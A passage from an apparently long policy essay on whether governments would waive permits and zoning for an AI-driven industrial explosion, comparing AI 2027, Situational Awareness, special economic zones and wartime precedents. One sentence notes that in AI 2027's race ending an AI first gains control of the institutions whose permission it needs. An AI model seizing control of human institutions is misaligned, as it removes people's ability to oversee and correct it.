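The team's later revisions mostly concern the pace of AI research, not construction. For example, its 2025 model has a later date for automated coding. In the interview, Kokotajlo described plans for another scenario, tentatively called AI 2030, with longer timelines and a recommended course of action.

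### Permits as a matter of national will

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Fortune (2026) describes it as a 165-page argument that governments and investors needed to recognise how soon AI could match general human ability, and what was at stake if the United States fell behind. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner expects a race to mobilise American industry, with electricity production growing by tens of per cent before 2030.

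His trillion-dollar computing cluster would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, according to a passage quoted in a comment on the forum post *New Bloomberg article on data center buildouts pitched to the US government*. Using the cost of a smaller cluster, the commenter calculates that a trillion dollars would pay for only about 37 gigawatts.

An online summary of the essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, lists environmental review, permitting and utility regulation as barriers to building this quickly. It describes natural gas as the obvious and physically feasible solution. On this view, the United States could power the cluster if it chose to, and slow permits are a failure of political will.

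Aschenbrenner's plan would require a much smaller regulatory waiver than the scenario in AI 2027. Its hundred gigawatts is about a twentieth of the capacity waiting in American interconnection queues, so a government could move one national project to the front without changing the rules for everyone else.

Political will might still not be enough to build power plants quickly. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with recognising early that power would be a tighter limit than chips, but reports that delivery times for large gas turbines have reached six years. A company with every permit could still wait years for a turbine, unless the government moved it ahead of other customers.

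A government could also speed up AI without building anything, by merging companies' existing computing resources. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, this would probably bring progress forward by about a year. In AI 2027, the president orders such a merger, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2027 a full national project could reach the computing scale otherwise expected at the end of the decade.

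Aschenbrenner has since started a hedge fund based on his thesis, and it manages more than $1.5 billion. He evidently still expects a large buildout, but an investor can profit from scarce electricity even if permitting stays slow.

### Shulman's robot economy

In AI 2027, AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses before there are enough robots. For a longer discussion of this idea, Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Carl Shulman, a researcher who describes a fast-growing robot economy.

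The first stage would need little construction, as with Davidson and Hadshar's AI-directed workers, though labour and safety laws would matter more. Once the existing factories were full of robots, governments would have to approve more new sites each year.

### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from product development, the decision to use a product, and its diffusion through society, so a better AI model speeds up only part of the process. Diffusion of a very disruptive technology may require changes to companies, social norms and laws, and they find that diffusion is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

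Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and compares AI with the electrification of factories, where owners had to reorganise production before they benefited from electric motors. Prospect reports that he and Kapoor also cite hospitals' attempts to use AI to predict medical conditions.

Much of this evidence is about persuading other people to use a technology. OpenBrain runs its own AI in its own factories, so it doesn't need to wait for a cautious hospital to adopt it. It does need permission to build, which can be delayed for different reasons. A hospital may be waiting for proof that an AI system is safe, which a more capable system could help provide. Neighbours may oppose a factory even if they already believe it is safe.

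Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that governments will keep their rules as AI becomes more valuable. The history of electric motors may not support this assumption, because few governments can have feared losing a war if their factories adopted the motors a few years late.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat AI as a magical solvent for human institutions. The waiving of red tape in AI 2027 fits that description fairly well. However, the scenario's race ending offers a mechanism for the later expansion, since AI first gains control of the institutions whose permission it needs.

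In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find a middle ground with AI 2027 because the two sides have different assumptions about what causes technological and social change. They still hold that barriers to deployment matter more than raw ability.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between these two in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that produces a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up, with human institutions slowing the gains. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, an AI model predicts that it could advance civilisation by decades in a year or two, and by far more in the decade after. Kokotajlo and Lifland praise Amodei's essay but note that he tells people who expect even wilder progress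 to "touch grass".

His company, Anthropic, has since published a policy paper asking the American government to lease military and Energy Department land for data centres, which would avoid state and local zoning. It also proposes faster environmental reviews, and powers to require grid connections for projects critical to national security. AI 2027 leaves out legal routes such as the use of federal land, although this one would help a few large data centres more than thousands of factories.

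### What would have to happen

Each timeline depends on a political choice that outsiders could observe.

| Scenario | Political event it needs | Sign that it is happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027 | The United States and China exempt whole areas from ordinary approvals in 2028 | A law or order overrides state and local permits, courts let it stand, and construction starts within months |
| *Situational Awareness* | The American government makes power for AI a national priority | Officials use emergency powers to move AI power plants ahead of other projects |
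| Shulman's robot economy | Governments keep approving new sites after existing factories fill up | Approved factory capacity doubles from one year to the next |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Governments keep safety rules in place despite pressure to drop them | Hospitals and other risky workplaces still need lengthy trials for very capable AI |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Institutions adapt enough for a decade of very fast progress, but keep their checks | Drug approvals speed up while regulators continue to require trials |

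Some early signs favour faster construction. In January 2025, the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) treated power and permitting as part of the country's competitiveness in AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed zones for data centres in *Special Compute Zones*, citing competition from China and the Middle East. But in late July 2026, eighteen months after the White House assessment, Heatmap (2026) reported that a bipartisan deal on permitting was still only a possibility for the current Congress. The zones in AI 2027's slowdown ending go from announcement to working factories in three months.

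## Special economic zones for factories and AI

Governments have been creating special economic zones for decades, and several now plan them for chips and AI. South Korea, which has one of the most detailed plans, hopes to prepare a site for chip factories in under five years.

### What a zone can change

A zone lets a government change rules in one place without changing them everywhere. For example, it can put one body in charge of permits that would otherwise come from several. Brookings' *How Advanced Industrial Zones can help states thrive in the electro-industrial economy* describes how Massachusetts gave a specialised commission planning and permitting powers over Devens, an enterprise zone. South Korea's draft zone law would instead treat some permits required by other laws as granted. It would also shorten environmental assessments and let factories cover more of their land, according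 to Kim Hyun-dong (2026), in *초광역특구에 규제특례 320개…로봇·자율차·바이오 규제 푼다*.

Zones can also change taxes, customs duties and rights to land. Zawya's *First Omani investor announced for AI Special Economic Zone* (2026) reports that companies in Oman's new AI zone get tax and customs exemptions and the right to use land they don't own. Changes to labour rules are usually more controversial. *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions* (Jung, 2026) describes a Korean proposal to let some highly paid researchers work more than the legal limit of 52 hours a week. Other proposals would let manufacturers use more agency workers and keep staff on fixed-term contracts for four years instead of two.

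A zone has much less effect outside its boundary. A factory with every permit still needs electricity from power stations and lines elsewhere, and water that farms and towns may also want. People who live next to the zone, or along the route of its power line, can still object.

National courts usually keep their powers too. Court injunctions have stalled a planned airport at Saemangeum, a coastal area where the Korean government is trying to attract industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Mega Special Zone Special Act to Be Enacted Within the Year*.

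### How earlier zones have done

Shenzhen is the most famous success. It was a minor settlement on the border with Hong Kong when China created its first special economic zones in 1980–81, and it is now a centre of the country's technology industry. *Location Is Everything*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives figures for other Chinese zones. In 2014, Suzhou Industrial Park took up 3.4 per cent of Suzhou's land and produced about 15 per cent of the city's output, roughly five times as much per hectare as the rest of the city. In 2025, China's 179 high-tech zones accounted for 14.5 per cent of national output.

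These figures show that a lot of industry is in zones, but not that the zones created it. If a company would otherwise have built its factory elsewhere in the country, building it in a zone raises the zone's output but not the country's.

Judging zones by their successes can overstate the effect of lighter rules. China had 2,543 development zones at its last full count, in 2018. If lighter rules made no difference and each zone had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a boomtown, two or three would still be expected to become one. Governments also tend to put zones where growth is already likely. Most of China's are in its richer eastern provinces, and Shenzhen borders Hong Kong.

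A fairer test of zones counts failures as well as successes, as in MIT research, cited by CSIS, on 110 industrial parks near major Chinese cities. Productivity rose in the areas surrounding 70 per cent of the parks, while the other 30 per cent brought no gain or a slight loss. City officials with connections to provincial leaders were more likely to get a park, and parks chosen for political reasons helped the local economy less. Because all the parks were near major cities, the research provides little evidence about zones in remote places, where AI 2027's robot factories might go.

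South Korea has created 1,281 zones of 67 types, and only 15 of its 226 municipalities have never had one. Jeong-rok, an organiser of the campaign against the new zone law, gave these numbers at a seminar that Kim Ga-hui describes in *초광역특구법의 실체는 기업·소수 독점 특혜*. He argues that the regions outside Seoul have declined despite the zones. We don't know how they would have done without zones, but a zone can't give a town much advantage if nearly every other town has one.

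None of this evidence measures how much sooner a factory opened because it was in a zone, which is what matters most for an industrial explosion. A park could raise productivity by bringing skilled people together without speeding up permits.

### What governments and companies are planning now

Of the five current plans considered here, only Oman's is a zone already established by law. *Royal Decree 50/2026 Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone* (decree.om, 2026) creates the zone in the governorate of Muscat. *Oman establishes AI Special Zone in Muscat* (WAM, 2026) reports that projects there get the incentives in Oman's 2025 law on special zones. In July, officials chose a site near Muscat's airport, according to *Strategic airport location for Oman’s AI Special Zone* (Prabhu, 2026).

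The zone seems fairly small. The first private developer has a plot of about 105,000 square metres and hopes to attract chip, quantum computing and cybersecurity companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oman to Scale AI Ecosystem With New Special Economic Zone* describes a strategy of applying AI in fields such as logistics and healthcare rather than developing the most advanced models.

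South Korea's plans are far larger. In June 2026 the government announced three "megaprojects", for chips, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines). Samsung and SK hynix have pledged 800 trillion won, about $565 billion, for chip factories in and around Gwangju, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects*.

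The zone law meant to speed up these projects is still a bill. The ruling party introduced one version with exemptions from labour law and another without the main labour exemptions. Both versions list about 320 exemptions, and companies could also ask officials to suspend other rules. Officials told reporters they hadn't counted how many of the exemptions were new.

A parliamentary committee has until 31 January 2027 to work on the bill, according to Shin's *초광역권전략산업특구 특위 구성 결의안…與 주도로 국회 본회의 통과*. Unions, employers and the government reached their first agreement on 1 December after more than two months of talks, but it didn't cover working hours or fixed-term contracts (Segye Ilbo's *‘초광역특구’ 노사정 첫 합의…격차 완화 협력키로*). The government hopes to designate one zone in each region in the first half of 2027.

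The government also wants to cut the time it takes to create a chip industrial park from more than ten years to under five. Officials would handle permits, compensation for landowners and design at the same time instead of one after another. This depends on an amendment to a separate law, which legislators proposed in July.

Korea has already passed one law supporting chip factories, after 18 months of deadlock in parliament, according to The Korea Herald's *Long-stalled chip bill clears National Assembly*. The law allows special chip clusters outside the Seoul area and exempts some projects from licensing requirements. Legislators removed an exemption from the 52-hour limit to get it through, and the same issue is now holding up the zone law. Even a government that wants lighter rules can therefore spend a long time getting parliament to approve them.

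Work has begun without the zone law. The government held a groundbreaking ceremony for the megaproject in the Chungcheong region on 16 November. The Gwangju chip site will take longer because it is a military airport, which the government plans to relocate by 2028.

The United States and the Philippines announced their zone in April 2026. It would cover 4,000 acres on the island of Luzon and produce electronics, chips and processed minerals for American allies, according to Daily Tribune's *US, Phl plan economic zone to boost supply chains* (2026). The plan is joint rather than American-run, and The Ritz Herald's *U.S. and Philippines to Launch Historic 4,000-Acre Economic Security Zone in Luzon* says the two countries still have to agree on how to govern the zone.

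An American official unveiled a ceremonial marker at the site of the Pax Silica Industrial Hub in the Philippines on 30 May (Gulf News, *Philippines*). Two months later the zone was still only a proposal, and critics were warning about lost sovereignty, displaced farmers and environmental damage (Seth 2026, *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*).

The American zones are also proposals. The Institute for Progress wants the federal government to create Special Compute Zones, each with room for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, the institute's Tim Fist proposes that the government choose sites such as federal land, "where local control is limited", and old coal plants. The government would use the Defense Production Act to waive environmental reviews and move the zones' orders for turbines and transformers to the front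 of the queue. In return, AI companies would have to protect their systems against foreign spies and saboteurs.

The plan also relies on an emergency exception in the White House council's rules on environmental review. The council repealed those rules in 2025, so this part of the plan would now need another legal basis.

OpenAI proposed AI economic zones in late 2024. PYMNTS's *An OpenAI Push for ‘Digital Enterprise Zones’ May Supercharge US AI Development* describes the proposal, which includes faster permits for data centres and chip plants, tax incentives, and a national law to help build power lines and fibre networks. The law would help because zones can't solve the problem of building power lines on their own.

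| Plan | Legal status | Building work | Main industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oman's AI zone | Law since spring 2026 | Site chosen in July 2026; no construction reported | AI companies and start-ups |
| South Korea's zone law | Bill in parliament, December 2026 | One megaproject has broken ground without it | Chips, data centres, robots, self-driving cars, biotechnology |
| Luzon zone, Philippines | Announced by both governments | A ceremonial marker | Electronics, chips, data centres, minerals |
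| Special Compute Zones, United States | Think-tank proposal | None | Large AI clusters and their power plants |
| OpenAI's economic zones, United States | Company proposal | None | Data centres and chip plants |

### Do any of them plan for robots that build robots?

None of these plans provides for robots building robots at scale. South Korea comes closest, but its robot measures are ordinary product and workplace rules. The government plans to publish a safety guide for humanoid robots, set conditions under which mobile industrial robots can work without fences, and create a certificate for legged robots that move outdoors. The fence rules help factories where people and robots work side by side, but they would matter much less in a fully automated factory because it would have almost no workers to protect.

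A separate bill for the Jeonbuk region, where Hyundai plans to invest at Saemangeum, has 31 special provisions, six of them for robots and vehicles. It passed a parliamentary committee on 2 December but isn't law yet (Kim Yang-geun (2026), in *전북특별법 개정안, 국회 행안위 통과…새만금 '날개'*). It would give Jeonbuk priority in the national robot industry plan, which is normal support for an industry that employs people.

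A zone designed for ordinary factories could still be useful later if robots became good enough to build other robots. Companies could install these robots in the zone's existing buildings, much as OpenBrain converts car plants in AI 2027. But governments haven't decided whether they would let such factories multiply.

### Who decides and who benefits

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large AI companies, opposes zones for data centres. Its statement *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* argues that zones lack ways for communities to hold companies to account, and that the benefits rarely reach the people who live there. The statement is short and mostly concerns tax breaks for companies that invest in poor areas, so it provides little evidence about zones that speed up permits but charge normal taxes. The point about accountability applies to both kinds of zone,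 because faster permits often give residents fewer chances to object.

Korean opponents make the same argument about a bill. Seven political parties and 84 groups demanded its withdrawal in November, according to Pressian's *"기업엔 특혜 주는데, 주민 지키는 장치 없다" 정당·시민사회, 초광역특구법 일제 비판*. One campaigner said the bill shut out residents, local governments and local councils. The claim is partly wrong, since local governments would apply for the zones and help write the plans. But the final decision would rest with national committees, the prime minister and the industry minister.

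The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry sees the zones as a way to stop jobs and people leaving the regions for Seoul, and the Korea Enterprises Federation argues they will work only if they are fast and flexible (Kwon (2026), in *재계, 초광역특구 규제완화 환영…"신속한 입법 필요"*). Neither argument addresses the complaint about who gets to decide.

Brookings has a better reply, though it doesn't address AI Now directly. It proposes that communities help choose each zone and agree in advance on what companies may build there and what residents get in return. Officials could then quickly permit projects that fit the agreement, under continued public oversight. Data centre developers could be asked to pay for power lines, water systems and training that other local factories would also use. Residents would help shape the plan at the start, instead of fighting each project after a company announced it.

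This could work well for a zone that grows slowly. But if a zone starts a tenth full and its factories double every year, it runs out of space in a little over three years. The residents would then have to agree to a much bigger zone than the one they had approved, or the growth would have to move elsewhere.

Automation would also weaken the usual argument that local residents benefit. Brookings finds that factories tend to do more for a local economy than data centres, because they create more jobs and attract more suppliers. A factory run by robots would create few jobs. Residents would have to benefit through taxes or direct payments, and zones often waive taxes.

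Some critics want a zone with different rules. At a protest in Gwangju on 3 December, a local official of the Rebuilding Korea Party supported the chip factories but wanted the law to require companies to hire locally and reinvest some of their profits in the region. Pressian's *광주 시민사회·군소정당 "초광역특구법은 재벌특혜·지역수탈"…이재명 정부 국정쇄신 촉구* reports that a union leader at the same protest wanted the chip cluster to succeed, but without longer working hours or weaker environmental rules.

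### Mines, power lines and suppliers outside the zone

While a zone is small, it can grow quickly without its own mines by outbidding other customers for metals on the world market. Suppose a zone starts by using 0.1 per cent of the world's copper and doubles its use every year. It would need 1 per cent after a little over three years, 10 per cent after almost seven, and all of it after ten. So mining permits in other countries might hardly matter for several years and then limit growth quite suddenly. Those countries would have to start permitting more mining long before that, because a new mine takes years to approve.

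Electricity limits growth much sooner, because a zone can't import it from the other side of the world. Each Special Compute Zone could need as much power as several nuclear plants produce, and the proposal reports that a new American transmission line takes ten years on average. The United States built around 4,000 miles of new lines in 2013 but now builds close to 500 miles a year. A zone that approved factories in a month would still have to wait for its power line unless it generated its own electricity.

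Solar panels inside the zone wouldn't supply nearly enough power. A solar farm typically needs five to ten acres per megawatt, so panels covering all 4,000 acres of the Luzon zone would produce at most about 0.8 gigawatts in full sun. That is less than a sixth of what one Special Compute Zone is meant to supply, and the panels would leave no room for factories. Gas plants take up much less space, but GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, is reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Moving a zone's order to the front of the queue makes another customer wait, so it can help a few zones but not a whole economy that doubles every year.

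The Luzon zone also relies on transport links outside its boundary. Hilotin's *Philippines* describes a wider programme of railways, ports and power projects to connect Clark, near the planned site, with Manila and other cities. Each project has its own route and neighbours.

A government can deal with some of this by extending the special rules beyond the zone. Critics of South Korea's bill say it would do so by making it easier to build dams, convert farmland and forest, redirect irrigation water to industry, and set up large renewable energy areas where one approval would replace permits under 44 other laws. Jeong-rok, who opposes the bill, estimates that Korea's planned chip factories and data centres need about 40 gigawatts of extra power, equal to the output of 40 large nuclear reactors. Even half that would require building in many places that have no chip factories.

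Extending the rules this far would remove more of the delays but also affect far more people. Farmers at the Gwangju protest objected to losing land and to industry getting priority for water and power. The Jeonbuk bill has more cautious provisions for the grid, which is too congested to carry all the region's renewable electricity. It would require the national government to draw up measures to relieve the congestion, but drawing them up would not by itself add transmission capacity.

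A zone could probably support the early part of an industrial explosion, especially if it had spare grid capacity and buildings ready for robots. Supporting many doublings would be much harder. Even South Korea's five-year target for a chip park would be slow for an economy that could double every year.

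## Whether rivalry between states would remove the delays

People who expect governments to waive their rules usually point to rivalry. If one country keeps its factories waiting for permits and another doesn't, the first falls behind, and its government comes under pressure to stop making them wait. Binder uses a version of this argument, and Kokotajlo, in his interview with Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations. The argument has five steps:

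1. A fast-growing country overtakes a slow-growing one within a few years.
2. Governments notice early enough to respond.
3. They have the power to waive the rules.
4. The rules are what actually holds up construction.
5. The public accepts the waiver or can't stop it.

No country has ever had a rival whose economy doubled every year, so we can't test this directly. But governments have often wanted to build something quickly because of a hostile power, and we can learn quite a lot about the last four steps from those cases.

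### How quickly a country would fall behind

In the first part of his series, Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything they make. One does so, and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about 2.2 times the output of the second (e^1.6 / e^0.8).

Waiting for permits can have a similar effect to saving less. The table shows how soon the economy of a country that requires no approval would be twice as large as that of an initially equal country that does. It uses the growth equation with a fixed delay and Binder's rate of 0.788 a year.

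| Wait for approval | Share of capital that waits | Time until the country without a wait is twice as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | All of it | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | All of it | 1.7 years |
| 5 years | 5 per cent | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 5 per cent | 6.9 years |

The pressure to waive the rules depends on how far in advance companies can apply for permits. If approval takes two years and companies can apply early enough, a country could keep requiring permits for most of a decade before its rival was twice its size. Its government might prefer hiring more permit staff to waiving the rules. If every new factory has to wait for the last one to open, the rival would be twice the country's size in less than two years.

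Binder also points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. But a late start is less dangerous than slow growth, because the gap stays fourfold if the second country then doubles every year too, while the gaps in the table keep widening.

The gap could also widen because large economies grow faster than small ones. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a simple formula in which a country that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years, with k the same for every country. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller one hasn't doubled, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. Under this formula, a few years of slow permitting at the beginning would set a country back far more than the same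 years later on.

Forethought doubts that a leading country could outgrow everyone else, mainly because countries can copy each other. It expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, so an American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots. Most new manufacturing would then take place outside the United States even if the United States led in AI. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the others only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

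If every country can rent the same AI, falling behind would be less permanent, because a country that kept its permit requirements could buy robots later and catch up. But those requirements would also have more effect on where factories went in the meantime, because companies would have more reason to choose a country that lets them build.

### Would governments notice in time?

The United States began to rearm fairly early. In May 1940, days after Germany invaded France and nineteen months before Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories had made only about 2,000 military aircraft the year before.

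Germany took much longer to deal with its dependence on Russian gas. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but in 2021 Germany still got more than half of its imported gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas. Chancellor Scholz announced plans to build two terminals three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

In both cases an invasion forced the decision, and in Germany eight years of warnings had not been enough. A rival's growth might never produce an event as obvious as an invasion. In Binder's model, machinery output doubles within months of full automation, but electricity output takes about four years to double. A government that watched its rival's robot factories would therefore notice the growth much sooner than one that watched its electricity figures.

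AI does have the advantage that politicians are already talking about a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American officials and companies use this talk to argue against regulation. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Companies have commercial reasons to say this whether or not they believe it.

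A government that notices a fast-growing rival can also try to slow it down. A commenter on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a long enough head start, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips to China. Binder mentions that it also temporarily put export controls on an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. A president may find it much easier to impose an export control than to overrule thousands of county planning boards at home.

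### Can they waive the rules?

Governments can change construction rules very quickly when the legislature agrees. Georgia had held up a fuel pipeline by refusing to let the builders take land for it. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, Congress passed the Cole Act, which let builders take land for pipelines needed for national defence.

In May 2022, Germany's parliament passed a law to speed up gas terminal projects, effective 1 June. Agencies could skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals if the gas supply was at risk. The law cut the time for public comment to about two weeks and sent lawsuits straight to the Federal Administrative Court, with no appeal. This was close to a complete waiver, although it applied only to a list of named projects.

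Leaders have less power when they act without a legislature. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. An order waiving state building permit requirements for AI factories could face the same objection, unless an existing law such as the Defense Production Act authorised it.

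In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Abiri reports that the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senators might be more willing to override a zoning board than state rules about AI itself, but the race argument failed here even though Congress was generally friendly to AI companies.

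### What still takes time after a waiver

Germany's first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened on 17 December 2022, less than ten months after Scholz's announcement. It is probably the best modern example of a democracy building heavy infrastructure quickly because of a hostile state. But the terminal itself was an existing ship. Builders had to extend a jetty and lay a pipeline of about 26 kilometres, and they could use some of the energy company Uniper's work on an earlier terminal plan that it had dropped.

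A country that wanted to double its electricity supply would have to build power stations, because it couldn't rent them. Even if every American power plant that opened in 2024 had received its grid connection agreement instantly, most would still have needed two or three years to start operating, partly because of equipment shortages.

The Second World War shows the same thing on a larger scale. American aircraft production rose from about 26,000 in 1941 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling roughly every 19 months. Few permits stood in the way, the government paid for many of the factories, and carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942. Production by robots might grow faster, since the factories of the 1940s had to find and train millions of workers.

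The American economy as a whole grew much more slowly than aircraft production. Output rose by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, little more than half the 30 per cent that Erdil and Besiroglu require for explosive growth. Some of that increase came from putting unemployed people and idle factories to work.

A shortage of steel, more than a lack of permission, delayed the Big Inch, an oil pipeline from Texas to the East Coast. Officials twice refused steel for the pipeline in 1941 because other projects needed it more. They changed their minds in 1942, after German submarines had sunk many of the tankers that carried the oil, and crews then built more than 1,200 miles of pipeline in about a year.

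### Cold War projects that stalled anyway

American nuclear power stalled halfway through the United States' more than forty years of competition with the Soviet Union. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and none after 1978, and eventually cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Shoreham, a plant they finished on Long Island, never sold power commercially. In 1983 the surrounding county decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. New York State backed the county, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion.

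The federal government wanted Shoreham to open, so local opponents clearly defeated a national policy during a superpower rivalry. The case has two weaknesses as evidence about AI. First, demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities had less need for new reactors, and high interest rates made them more expensive. Second, nobody expected nuclear power stations to decide the Cold War. Construction continued where reactors did matter to the rivalry, and the US Navy commissioned 62 nuclear submarines of a single class between 1976 and 1996.

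Supersonic airliners are a better test of the race argument, because their supporters used it openly. President Kennedy launched an American programme in 1963 to compete with Concorde. In 1964, the American government tested the public's reaction to sonic booms by producing more than 1,200 of them over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with them. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner first, in December 1968. Congress still ended the American programme's funding in March 1971, against President Nixon's wishes, and regulators later banned civil supersonic flight over land.

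The decision turned out to do the country very little harm, since only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service. A country that turned down robot factories might lose far more. But the members of Congress who voted in 1971 didn't know how few Concordes would sell, and they had heard many warnings that the country would lose its leadership.

Local opposition has helped stop even weapons projects. In 1979 President Carter planned to hide 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Ranchers and the Mormon Church objected, and President Reagan, who also had military and financial doubts about the plan, dropped it in 1981. The Air Force later put 50 of the missiles in existing silos. A robot company facing opposition might similarly start in existing car plants.

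The MX plan suggests that even a desert can be hard to build on. The plan had a stronger national security case than almost any factory, the federal government already owned most of the land, and very few people lived there.

### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

If rivalry doesn't reliably overcome local opposition in democracies, countries with less opposition might win the race. Forethought thinks the winner depends on what drives AI progress. A software-driven explosion would probably happen in the United States, which has most of the chips. If better chip designs were also necessary, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would matter too. China and the Gulf states would gain most if progress depended on factories, mines and power stations, and Forethought says authoritarian countries "might generally be favoured" in expanding them.

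In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build human-level AI but win the race to industrial dominance. They also discuss the idea that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead. Rich economies have taken roughly that long to double, so the comparison makes some sense for ordinary growth, which comes largely from better technology. It doesn't fit the growth Binder models, where a country copies its existing factories. That country could make twice as many shells and drones as its rival, but they wouldn't be 30 years more advanced.

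Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump's personalist rule* points out that the world's richest countries are mostly democracies, and that the exceptions, apart from Singapore, are mostly small countries that live on natural resources. The pattern was even clearer 25 years ago, before China had caught up as much. This counts against a general authoritarian advantage, but a country's wealth is weak evidence of how fast it can build, since a government could be bad at inventing things and still be very good at construction.

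Authoritarian governments don't always use their power to build. China stopped approving new nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and didn't resume until October 2012, and then only on the coast. When the national government halts projects like this, developers have no independent court to turn to. Local protests sometimes stop projects too. In July 2013, officials in Jiangmen, in southern China, cancelled a large uranium processing plant a day after a street protest. So authoritarian governments' advantage in building quickly is real but probably smaller than the usual picture of China suggests.

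Democracies can also narrow the gap by changing their laws, as Germany did. Any advantage authoritarian states had in issuing permits would be largest in the first years, before voters and legislatures in democracies had reacted.

### Why the race might defeat itself

Abiri accepts that AI matters for national security but thinks deregulation makes countries less secure. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules to win the AI race, and argues that this policy rests on three false promises.

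The first argument for loosening AI rules is that it would secure a lasting lead. He thinks AI spreads too quickly for that, since the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The second is that it would speed up innovation, but he replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that it would improve security. Without rules, he instead expects more disinformation and hacking in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. If every country drops its safeguards for fear of the others, they all end up in more danger and none gets ahead.

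Abiri is writing about safety oversight of AI, and his first point doesn't apply well to building permits. A rival can copy an algorithm in months but would have to build its own steelworks, so a lead in factories could last longer than a lead in software. His second point applies better to permits. A developer may prefer the certainty of an answer within a year to slightly weaker rules, and when a government suspends its rules by emergency order, companies have little idea what will apply after the emergency ends.

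The argument about a race that nobody wins applies only partly to permits. If two countries both abolish a two-year wait, then as in an arms race, neither gains on the other, but both economies grow faster and both populations could become richer. They lose whatever the permits protected, such as clean air, farmland or a say in what gets built next door. If most of the new factories made weapons, the result would be much closer to the trap that Abiri describes.

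Rivalry would also put much less pressure on states to remove delays if they agreed to limit the race, but Binder doubts that they could. He argues that even if the United States and China both stopped, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and the temptation to cheat would never go away. Forethought's notes on its interview with him describe low-growth restraint as unstable for the same reason.

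In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles to two sites each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one. The treaty held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew. The two countries also agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. An important difference is that satellites could see missile defence sites but not inside laboratories.

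Power stations and robot factories are easy to see from space, so countries could probably verify a limit on industrial growth more easily than a limit on AI research. Other countries could still join the race, but they would need advanced chips, and the lithography machines for making those come from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States and China could probably stop most of these countries for some years if they both wanted to.

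Neither government seems to want that yet. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries agreed to talk but set no limit on what either may build. A few days later President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

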